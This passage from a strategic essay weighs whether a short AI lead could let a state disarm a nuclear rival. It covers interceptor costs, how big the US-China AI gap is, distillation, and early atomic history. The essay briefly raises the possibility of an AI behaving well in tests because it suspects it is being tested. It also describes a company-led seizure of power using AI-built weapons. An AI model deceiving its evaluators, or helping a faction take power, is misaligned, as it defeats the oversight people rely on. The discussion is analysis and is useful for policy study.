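AI would help an attacker soonest with hacking, but Winter-Levy gives three reasons why hacking is hard to rely on. Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected that any state has. An attacker would need to stay inside them for a long time, and if the rival noticed, it might think a nuclear attack had begun. The attacker also cannot test its program on the real network. The American system alone has more than 150 parts, some of which use different software or are not digital at all. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. AI could perhaps help find them, but would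 not make a bomb strong enough to reach them easier to deliver.

Communications with submarines are vulnerable because only very low radio frequencies penetrate seawater. The United States uses huge transmitters on land, with aircraft as a backup. According to Pimpale, the aircraft transmit at about 200 kilowatts and the land stations at 1.8 megawatts, so an enemy could jam the aircraft's signals with a land station of its own.

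But a submarine cut off from its government still has its missiles. British captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain is destroyed. Russia has a system called Perimeter for retaliating after an attack on its leaders. Winter-Levy says it was designed to work automatically, while Pimpale thinks it only passes the decision to officers in a bunker. In either case, disrupting command would probably delay retaliation by minutes or hours. The delay helps the attacker only if it can find the remaining weapons in that time.

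### Intercepting the survivors

A defence can try to stop a missile at three points in its flight. While its engines burn, the missile is bright, slow and still in one piece, but an interceptor has to be close to reach it in time. It then coasts through space for about 20 minutes and may release several warheads and many decoys. Without air resistance, a light balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defence may have to shoot at both. The balloons fall behind once they and the warheads enter the atmosphere, but by then the defence has less than 30 seconds left and can protect only a small area.

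The United States has 44 interceptors to defend the whole country against long-range missiles. Pimpale estimates that each has a 55% chance of hitting its target. Suppose an American strike on China missed one submarine with 12 missiles, each carrying one warhead and no decoys. The United States could fire four interceptors at each of eight warheads and three at each of the other four. If every shot were independent, this would stop all 12 warheads just under half the time.

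Pimpale proposes three improvements. Cheaper ground-based missiles would each carry many small interceptors. Lasers would distinguish warheads from decoys by vaporising a little of each object's surface, which would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a warhead. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit would attack missiles while their engines were still burning.

The orbital defence needs so many interceptors because satellites at that height cannot stay above one place, so most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so stopping ten fired together from the same place would take 100,000. Salvos are a serious problem because submarines can fire them quickly. In 1991 a Soviet submarine fired all 16 of its missiles in under four minutes.

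Pimpale estimates that the 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion, half to build them and half to launch them. This assumes that launches cost $100 per kg and each interceptor costs $100,000. If launches cost about $1,600 per kg, as they do now, and each interceptor cost what the government estimated for a similar plan in 1988, adjusted for inflation, the total would be $250–300 billion. The United States could still afford that over several years, but the satellites would need replacing regularly. Winter-Levy cites a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a complete defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

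### Whether AI would reverse the cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale mainly argues that cost, more than physics, has protected nuclear retaliation. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the country leading in AI would spend ten cents on interceptors for every dollar its rival spent on missiles. The rival could then no longer protect its ability to retaliate by building more missiles.

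That price would require a hundredfold saving, far more than AI is likely to achieve without robots. For example, Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to $3 million, but each one also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials. With the silo, the cost falls from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. Several interceptors could share a launch site, which would increase the saving.

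Even a very cheap interceptor may not be enough. Suppose it costs $100,000, the defence fires four at each object, and a $1 million missile releases one warhead and ten decoys. The defence must then fire 44 interceptors, for $4.4 million. If lasers could identify the decoys perfectly, the defence would need only four, for $400,000. So the result depends more on telling warheads from decoys than on the interceptor's price.

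The cost ratio looks worse for interceptors in orbit. On Pimpale's own figures, the leader would need another 10,000 interceptors, costing $2 billion, for each additional missile that a rival can fire from the same place. In 2024 the Pentagon put the cost of its new Sentinel missile programme at about $141 billion for 400 deployed missiles, or roughly $350 million each, including silos and command centres. At that price, the leader would spend almost six dollars for every dollar the rival spent. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a lower requirement of about 1,600 interceptors for one North Korean missile, and many times that for a modern missile whose engines burn out sooner. At 1,600, the extra interceptors would cost $320 million, about as much as the missile.

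However, these figures leave out the strike that would come before the defence. If it destroyed 90% of the rival's missiles, the rival would have to build ten for every one it wanted to survive. At $350 million each, one surviving missile would cost $3.5 billion, so the ratio would favour the leader even if the defence cost $2 billion per missile. That doesn't include the cost of the weapons used in the strike. Pimpale's argument is therefore stronger for the whole scheme than for missile defence alone.

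The rival's best response would be to build hiding places instead of missiles. An empty shelter needs little more than concrete and a door, but the attacker may have to use a warhead on it. However, a satellite network that can find one launcher in the open can find a hundred for little extra cost. AI could therefore give the attacker a cost advantage in finding exposed weapons, while the defender would probably keep its advantage in decoys and shelters.

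Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. That may be right for Russia, which has no comparable AI industry, but it is doubtful for China, which is only months behind the United States. Pimpale expects the missile defence to take three to five years to build, so China would get similar savings long before the United States finished, unless China fell much further behind.

### Bombs that do not arrive by missile

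Fearon argues that even a perfect missile defence would not protect a country, because a rival can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. It could smuggle small bombs into that country's cities, perhaps with a shipment of drugs, or leave them on the seabed near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon also repeats a suggestion that states worried about their missile submarines being detected in the ocean could put them in large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy ships and submarines cannot follow.

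Some of these options are better deterrents than others. A lake is smaller than an ocean, so satellites and drones dropped from the air might find a submarine there more easily. Smuggled bombs can deter a government only if it knows about them, but they have to stay secret from the police. A rival could announce that it had hidden some without saying where, but the leader might not believe it, and searching for them could start a war. Pimpale considers Poseidon a minor threat because it can reach only coastal targets, and sonar and torpedoes could protect a port.

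Goldstein and Salib describe a more desperate option, in which a state threatens to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory. Interceptors could not stop the detonation. But it would destroy the state first, so the threat would be credible only if the state's leaders thought they had nothing left to lose.

Fearon's strongest general point is that a defender can place its launchers at random, just as a general can place a reserve force by tossing a coin. The attacker then can't predict where the launchers are and has to observe each one, which decoys make harder. Fearon also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining so much misleading sensor data may be impossible for any computer, but the decoys are probably a bigger obstacle than the computation, as they are on the battlefield.

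Superintelligence might still get around these defences in ways nobody has thought of. Fearon objects that if AI can do anything physics allows, there is no defence against it and no useful policy to discuss. This objection is a good reason to ask for a specific mechanism, but it does not show that none exists.

### Working on the rival's will to retaliate

The leader might also try to ensure that its rival never decides to fire, which requires no strike on submarines or silos. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war. The leader could combine them with deniable sabotage and with propaganda that persuades the rival's elite that resistance is hopeless.

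The danger is that nobody knows in advance which demand a rival will refuse to tolerate. Its leader may accept several humiliations and then react violently to a minor one. AI might predict such decisions better than diplomats, but according to the essay, the rival's own AI advisers would help it recognise manipulation. This approach seems most likely to work against a rival that depends on the leading state for food, fuel or AI. It would probably take years, and its success would depend as much on the rival's politics as on the technology.

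### Whether rivals could adapt in time

States have protected their nuclear arsenals for decades by countering each new threat, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect this to continue. But *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that states succeeded only because technology moved slowly. The essay imagines the United States acquiring a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. In fact, missiles arrived in stages, which gave both sides time to build silos and submarines. If AI compressed decades of progress into a few years, a rival might not have that time.

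The reply is good, because past adaptation is weak evidence about a much faster race. Winter-Levy largely accepts this, and says that dangerous windows can open whenever AI creates a new threat faster than the other side adapts. The US Navy's success against Soviet submarines was partly a window of this kind, although it never came close to allowing a complete first strike.

The outcome also depends on how quickly the rival notices. It would be very unlikely to miss 100,000 interceptors or thousands of underwater drones, and it might respond by building more weapons or attacking early. It could install mesh, deploy decoys and raise alert levels in months, while Pimpale thinks the attacker would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. If these estimates are right, even a much less advanced rival would have time to act, though higher alert levels would also make an accidental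 launch more likely.

A sudden breakthrough in analysing existing data would be more dangerous. Suppose an American AI discovered how to find Chinese submarines in recordings the Navy already had. China might not know for months, and the United States could attack with missiles already in service. It would still have to destroy all of China's nuclear weapons at once, with only 44 interceptors to stop any missiles that survived and were launched. But undetected progress combined with existing weapons is the most plausible way for a short AI lead to threaten a nuclear arsenal.

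*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its deterrent. According to the essay, Russia is more vulnerable in the long run, despite its much larger arsenal, because it would fall further behind each year. Small nuclear powers are the most vulnerable, since they have fewer weapons to find and fewer places to hide them. This ranking seems right, but disarming even a small nuclear power could lead to many deaths. North Korea, for example, can already threaten Seoul with conventional artillery.

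### What leaders would have to believe

Lalwani asks her audience to imagine telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Before acting on that, the president would have to believe that:

- the AI had found every weapon and had not mistaken any real one for a decoy
- thousands of weapons, sensors and crews that had never done this together would succeed the first time
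- nobody had leaked or noticed months of preparation
- China had no other way to deliver a bomb
- no other nuclear power would join in or mistake the attack for one on itself, although American land-based missiles would fly over Russia on their way to China
- the country could bear whatever damage still got through
- waiting would be worse

Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success, because many uncertain steps depend on each other and nobody can rehearse them against the real target. This is convincing for the attack as a whole, but leaders could test some of its parts. A navy could predict where and when each enemy submarine would return to port and check those predictions for years. It could also test missiles and interceptors. It could not test whether the enemy would behave the same way in the last hour before a war, or whether every part of the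 attack would work at the same moment.

A president would also have to trust the AI, and its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence if it suspected it was being tested. Suppose the AI estimates a 90% chance of complete success, and the president thinks there is a one in five chance that its whole analysis is wrong. If a wrong analysis means failure, the chance of success is only 72%. Even if the AI's estimate were 99%, the chance of success would be only 79%.

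How much damage is acceptable is a political question, and Winter-Levy describes two views of it. Many academics think destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, because the rest would still be devastating. If a tenth of China's 600 warheads survived and reached the United States, there would be 60 nuclear explosions. American policy has long placed more value on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who agreed with that policy might attack without being certain of destroying every warhead, particularly if nuclear war already seemed unavoidable.

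Pimpale notes that a leader might instead reveal the capability and hope that the rival gives in without a fight. For that to work, the rival would have to believe most of the same things, and it would have a strong reason to disperse its weapons while it decided.

In peacetime, a state with the best AI and the strongest economy would have little reason to risk its cities on such a plan. Its leaders would be most tempted in a crisis, when they feared that the other side was about to fire. But by then the rival's submarines would probably be at sea and its launchers on the road, which would make the strike less likely to work.

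## How long an AI lead would last

Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) that Chinese AI models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Seven weeks earlier, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) had put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Both could be right, because a small difference in test scores can take many months to close.

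### The lead in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it calculated how much earlier an American model had reached the best Chinese model's score. The gap averaged seven months and was never shorter than four. It reached 14 months in 2024, just before a Chinese model overtook GPT-4.

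Those data end in December 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones and found a lag of four months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a rough guide to China's position too. But the four-month figure comes from a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The open models also scored 8 points lower on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data can therefore put the lag at four, six or eight and a half months, depending on how it is measured.

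The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which runs its own tests, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. In July it judged that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model at its release but was still behind the American frontier.

The measures that show near parity are mostly percentages. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which puts the gap on the Arena leaderboard at 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

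On Arena, people vote for the better of two answers, and the votes give each model a rating, as in chess. If the best model has a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, so people prefer its answer about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any predicted votes. People asking everyday questions may also miss differences that would matter a great deal to a codebreaker or a weapons laboratory.

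Estimates of the lead also depend on the choice of tests. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi-K3, which seemed at first to have caught up with the American frontier. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated that it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On Epoch's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks included none on hacking, chemistry or biology. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi-K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

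All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. For military purposes, it is more useful to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. That period is longer if the leader is improving faster than the rival. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead and gains 20 points a year, while the rival gains 12. The leader was at the rival's present level six months ago, but the rival will need ten months to reach the leader's. scaling01 estimates that the two fastest-improving Chinese companies would take 8.6 to 8.8 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April.

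The true gap may be wider than the gap between released models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 thinks Kimi-K3 looked so good partly because American companies were holding back their best models. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 believes they spend less time on safety testing, so they probably hold models back for less time. Six to nine months seems a reasonable estimate of the American lead in late 2026, perhaps somewhat more if unreleased models count. But a model that the Pentagon cannot yet use adds nothing to American military power.

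### How a rival catches up

Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, compares AI with the atomic bomb. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, but only nine countries have built a nuclear weapon, because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI ideas spread through published papers, open-weight models and researchers who move abroad, and AI chips are on general sale, though American export controls restrict some of them.

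Dotterrer reports that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, and that American companies spend about five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones. A rival with a fifth of the leader's computing power, using only published improvements, would match the leader's present model in about a year and a half. The estimate is crude because spending on data centres does not show how many chips went into one model. But Chinese models' measured lag is only about half as long, which suggests that Chinese companies use their chips better or have other help.

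Some of that help is distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that did this for $600, though that covered only the imitation, because the researchers started with a finished model from Meta. According to scaling01, Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation attempts to Chinese companies. Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025. Distillation may explain part of this, but following is also easier than leading, and companies can train their models to do well on popular tests.

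A rival can distil only a model whose answers it can see. A government could therefore prevent distillation by keeping its superintelligence secret, but the company that built it would lose the income from selling it. As a compromise, Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon post liaison staff at AI companies and get exclusive access to breakthrough models for a period before their public release. Three months of exclusive access would delay distillation by that long and give the armed forces the same head start on fielding. The companies would lose three months of sales, so the government would probably have to pay them.

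Theft could end a lead much more suddenly. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its first bomb. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have the finished product but would still need chips to run it. With a tenth as many chips, the thief could run only a tenth as many copies.

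Hiring probably matters less than it did. Modern War Institute figures show the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. Researchers also moved between countries less often. Nearly half of the roughly 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's R1 model had studied only in China, so China can increasingly train the people it needs.

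Superintelligence would change which of these routes matters most. Once AI does most of the research, a company can keep the results unpublished on its own servers, and few employees would know enough to take them to a rival. Rivals would then catch up more slowly through publications and hiring, but they would gain far more from a successful theft.

### From an AI lead to a gap in weapons

A simple model can only illustrate how an AI lead turns into a gap in weapons, because nobody knows the right values to put into it.

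Suppose two states have equally advanced technology, and each makes one year of progress per year. AI then multiplies the leader's research speed by $a$, and does the same for the rival $L$ years later. During those $L$ years, the leader makes $aL$ years of progress and the rival makes $L$, so the leader's laboratories end up $(a-1)L$ years ahead. After that, both sides progress at the same speed and the gap stays constant.

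At the faster pace, each year of fielding delay puts armed forces another $a$ years of progress behind their laboratories. If the leader's fielding delay is $F_l$ and the rival's is $F_r$, then once both sides are fielding the results of the faster research, the gap between their armed forces is

$$G = (a-1)L + a(F_r - F_l),$$

measured in years of progress at the old pace. In the table, a negative number means that the rival is ahead.

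| AI lead | Fielding delays | $a = 4$ | $a = 10$ | $a = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Equal | 1.8 years | 5.3 years | 17 years |
| 2 years | Equal | 6 years | 18 years | 58 years |
| 7 months | Leader one year slower | −2.3 years | −4.8 years | −13 years |
| 2 years | Leader one year slower | 2 years | 8 years | 28 years |

If one side has a seven-month lead and both sides face the same delays, the leader is about five years ahead if research runs ten times faster, and 17 years ahead if it runs 30 times faster. Physical testing probably limits the speed-up for submarines and large missiles to three to five times, so the gap there would be only one to two years.

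Research would have to run 35 to 52 times faster for a seven-month AI lead to reproduce the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead over Iraq. With a two-year lead, 11 to 16 times would be enough. The argument for a decisive advantage is therefore much stronger if the United States can lengthen its present lead.

A leader that fields new weapons slowly can lose its whole advantage. If research runs ten times faster, a seven-month lead is gone if the leader takes just over six months longer than its rival to field them. If it takes a year longer, the rival is ahead by almost five years. For a leader in that position, faster research makes the problem worse, because it falls further behind with each extra month of delay.

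The model assumes that AI speeds up both sides' research equally. If the leader had many more chips, its research might run ten times faster and the rival's only eight times faster. Each year, the gap would then widen by two years of research at the original pace.

### A company ahead of its own army

Tom Davidson, co-author of *The Industrial Explosion*, applies similar arithmetic inside one country. In *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, he supposes that research runs 30 times faster while the armed forces take three years to buy equipment, which would leave that equipment about 100 years out of date. Even a one-year delay would leave it 30 years out of date.

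A company, or a government faction that ignored procurement rules, could use the new technology straight away. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on its armed forces, and Davidson suggests that such a group might defeat them for $10 billion, a hundredth of that.

Ten billion dollars seems too little for an open battle. If both sides paid the same price for each weapon, the group would have a hundredth as many as the country's military, and under Lanchester's square law each would have to be 10,000 times as effective to match it. The group would also need hidden factories and test sites. The sum is more believable for a group that avoided a battle, for example by hacking military communications and seizing the country's leaders.

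Davidson's general point does not depend on that figure. If two rival states have the same fielding delay, neither gains an advantage from it. But a group within a country that has no procurement rules to follow gains an advantage from the army's whole delay. So a government could be safely ahead of every foreign rival and still be vulnerable to one of its own AI companies.

Davidson suggests automating procurement, slowing AI progress until procurement can keep up safely, and watching for secret weapons-building. Davidson acknowledges that automating procurement goes against the instinct of many people in AI safety to delay military AI. It would also leave less time to find out whether the AI could be trusted. Monitoring seems the easiest to defend, since it does not require the armed forces to rush anything into service.

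### Would a lead of months be enough?

In 2019 many people in AI safety still thought that gradual progress would keep any one project from getting far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. They often cited Paul Christiano, who expected a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, accepted that forecast but rejected the conclusion. He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered the rest of the world. The Germany of 1939, for example, would have been far stronger than the entire world of 1910. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough.

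Leads of that length are common in technology. Kokotajlo also thought a project could keep one for a few years, because AI would not make leaks, spying or the pressure to earn money 10 to 100 times greater. He therefore put the probability that one project could gain a decisive advantage, whether or not it chose to use it, at over 30%.

The comparison with 1910 overstates Germany's advantage, because its tanks and aircraft might soon have run out of fuel and spare parts in a world that made little of either. Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The original argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

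Suppose everyone gains ten ideas a year from public research, and the leading project has 30 secret ones, which put it three years ahead. If public research speeds up tenfold, everyone gains 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 secrets give the project a lead of less than four months. It would need 300 secrets to stay three years ahead.

Kokotajlo compares two completely secretive projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the first car's lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

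In the formula for $G$, each side's speed-up comes only from its own AI. If the rival instead got nine-tenths of the speed-up at the same time as the leader, through published research and products on sale, the five-year gap would shrink to about six months. So whether a short lead is enough depends heavily on how much of the speed-up the leader can keep to itself.

In the discussion of the review, one reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo thought it might. The suggestion seems right, since an army facing weapons 30 years more advanced than its own is at the same disadvantage whether that gap took 30 years or one year to develop. The lead in time still affects how soon the army can get similar weapons.

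Another reader argued that AI might speed up technology much more than the human activities through which secrets leak. Kokotajlo agreed that this probably makes a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. Christiano had accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war "handily", and that this could happen faster as progress accelerated. Christiano's doubts were about companies, so there is less disagreement about the United States and China than the original argument suggested.

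### Copying the weapons

A rival that caught up in AI would still have to catch up in weapons, which are much harder to copy than software. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the defence researchers Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex over the past 150 years that rising powers can no longer easily imitate the leader. They contrast Germany's rapid copying of British battleships before the First World War with China's long effort to match American stealth fighters.

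The Gillis told Gady (2019) that stolen plans are not enough, because they may be out of date or leave out production steps, and because much of the knowledge is in the heads of thousands of engineers and workers. An impurity in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong width can destroy an engine. Even a perfect copy of a part may corrode faster because of the metal next to it. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, but according to Mauro Gilli, its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

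By 2021 China was flying stealth fighters with Chinese engines in public. Complexity had delayed it for decades but had not stopped it.

The political scientist Robert Farley objected in The Diplomat (2019) that governments impose export controls because technical barriers alone are not high enough to stop technology from spreading. He also wondered whether Germany copied the British so quickly because a battleship with more big guns was easy to imitate. The Gillis replied in *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that some innovations are easier to copy than others, but that the growth in complexity over 150 years matters more. They also discussed Farley's point that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. That may do little to reassure the leading power about its balance with its closest rival.

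Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also responded to the Gillis in *Correspondence* (2019). Horowitz's theory of how innovations spread stresses money and reorganisation, so on his account technical difficulty explains only part of a rival's delay. A state could copy a stealth fighter perfectly and still not know how to use it, or it could gain more from a simpler weapon that suited its armed forces.

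AI could make copying harder or easier. A superintelligence might design weapons so intricate that no rival could work out how to make them, even with a captured example. That would increase $F_r$ and lengthen the leader's advantage. But a factory run by robots needs written instructions for every step, so a spy who stole its software would get much of the knowledge that today exists only in workers' heads. Andrea Gilli accepts that 3D printing might similarly make some components easier to reproduce, because it puts technical details into a standard form.

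The rival's own AI could also work through thousands of possible production faults, though the rival would still have to test the parts. On balance, AI seems likely to reduce the protection that complexity gives against copying, particularly by a rival with good factories. It would help a country much less if that country could not make the materials or the machine tools.

A rival may not need to copy the leader's weapons. Gady told the Gillis that an American aircraft carrier costs over $13 billion, while a missile that could hit it costs around $1 million at most, so China could buy about 13,000 missiles for the price of one carrier. Mauro Gilli answered that the leader can also force its rival to spend heavily, as the American B-1 bomber did with Soviet air defence. China has also built its own carriers, which suggests it does not think missiles are enough.

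### How the gap could end

The gap lasts as long as AI keeps research moving at the faster pace. If the leader is seven months ahead, both sides take equally long to field new weapons, and research runs ten times faster, the rival stays about five years of progress behind. The leader would have a new advantage with each generation of weapons, but only about six calendar months to use it before the rival fielded something similar.

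Progress will eventually slow as designs approach the limits of physics, materials or cost. Once the leader has fielded the best weapons it can make, the rival closes the gap in roughly $L + F_r - F_l$ years, the same window as for a single weapon. The model's exact figure is $G/a$, which is slightly shorter.

Suppose both sides take two years to field new technology, and weapons technology reaches its limit after the equivalent of 50 years of progress at the old pace. The leader's new weapons start entering service in year 2, and it fields the best possible ones in year 7. The rival fields them about six months later. The leader is therefore ahead for five and a half years, far longer than its seven-month AI lead, but never by more than about five years of progress at the old pace.

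Different technologies would reach their limits at different times. Small drones might reach theirs early, because engineers can test them quickly, while submarine detection might keep improving for decades. Once both sides have equally good drones, the side that can build more of them has the advantage. A leader with less industry than its rival could therefore win the research race and then fall behind in the weapons that matured first.

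The leader could also use its temporary advantage to stop the rival from catching up. It might cut off the rival's supply of chips, sabotage its data centres, or offer it a share of the benefits if it limits its own AI. This is the only way a lead of months could become permanent, and the leader would have to act before the gap closed.

A five-year lead is a weak basis for stopping a rival's AI programme by force. It is at most about a quarter of the lead that Aschenbrenner says the coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Stopping an AI programme might take less force than defeating an army, because the most advanced chips are concentrated in a limited number of large data centres. But the rival's government might see the destruction of those data centres as the start of a war for its survival.

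## What earlier weapons monopolies achieved

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It could have used them, or threatened to use them, to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and some American officers wanted to. It never tried, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. This monopoly is the closest precedent for one state building superintelligence first, but some other leads in military technology lasted longer and achieved more.

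| Lead | How it arose | Time to field in quantity | How long it lasted | What it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish weapons in Mexico, from 1519 | Centuries of separate development | None, because the invaders brought them | Throughout the conquest | Three centuries of rule |
| HMS Dreadnought, 1906 | Britain built a known idea fastest | Over two years to the second battleship | Under three years | No concessions from Germany |
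| US nuclear weapons, 1945 | Wartime crash programme | Six years to 400 bombs | Four years | Part of the credit for Japan's surrender, and perhaps Soviet caution |
| US stealth aircraft, 1983 | Secret research in the 1970s | Seven years to 59 aircraft | About 34 years | Quick victories over states without nuclear weapons |
| US guided bombs, from the late 1960s | Research during the Vietnam War | Over 30 years to become most of the bombs dropped | Eroded gradually | Much the same as stealth |

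### A monopoly with few bombs

The United States got the bomb first partly because its rivals could not mount a comparable effort. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) recounts that Germany never settled on a coherent strategy and Japan ran short of materials. The United States entered the war late and had an ocean on either side, so it could spend years turning a laboratory discovery into a weapon.

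The United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. The official count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994), but Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers.

| Year | Official count | Total explosive power (megatons of TNT) | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|---|
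| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The difference may be partly over what counts as a bomb, because the laboratory stored the nuclear cores separately from the casings and explosives. By any count, there were too few for the war planners had in mind. They thought defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). A witness recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947.

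Delivering the bombs was also difficult. Each weighed about four tons, and only modified B-29 bombers could carry one. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a dissertation chapter on the early American bomb programme, reports 46 of these aircraft at the end of the war, but only 23 in working order at the end of 1946. A year later there were 35, with 20 trained crews. Assembling 20 bombs would have taken about a month.

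Better designs ended the shortage much sooner than the 10 to 20 years planners had thought it might last. In the spring of 1948, the Los Alamos laboratory learned from tests in the Pacific how to get a larger explosion from less nuclear material, and how to use its more plentiful uranium in place of plutonium. The laboratory also switched to standard parts that workers could put together on an assembly line.

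The stockpile passed 400 bombs in 1951, six years after the first American test and two years after the first Soviet one. By common estimates, the Soviet Union had about 25 bombs by then and did not reach 400 until about 1956. Using 400 bombs as the threshold, the formula for the leader's window gives

$$W = L + F_r - F_l = 4 + 7 - 6 = 5 \text{ years},$$

all of them after the monopoly had ended. The threshold is generous to the United States, since a few dozen Soviet bombs could have destroyed the main cities of its European allies. But a state could similarly be the only one with superintelligence for years and have few weapons to show for it until a rival had caught up in AI.

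### Why the United States did not attack first

American war plans of the period relied on an early atomic attack on Soviet industry. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows how easily that led to the idea of attacking before the Soviet Union had its own atomic bombs. No defence could stop every bomber, so it seemed safest to destroy the bombers on the ground, along with the factories that made them.

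Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a preventive war in a secret memo. He was an adviser to a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini. In December 1947 the board urged the government to redefine aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put those paragraphs in brackets when they sent the report to Truman, noting that the decision was political.

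The best-known public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force removed him from his post. Time's *Background For War* reported that people kept talking about the idea after Truman had silenced his officials.

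Gentile's main explanation for the rejection is that Americans did not want to strike first and nobody could say what would justify doing so. It was unclear, for example, whether Soviet speeches about defeating capitalism would be enough. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

There were also good military reasons. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. It predicted that the attacks would leave Soviet morale largely intact and might even unite the population. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

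Truman therefore turned down an attack that would have killed a huge number of people and might well have failed. His restraint is weak evidence about how a president would act if a superintelligence made it possible to disable a rival's weapons programme overnight with few deaths, because both the moral and the military objections would be weaker.

### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off land access to the parts of Berlin it did not control, which lay deep inside its occupation zone in Germany. According to American Heritage's *Time Machine* (2025), it used a currency reform as a pretext and aimed to starve those areas into submission. The United States had about 50 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none.

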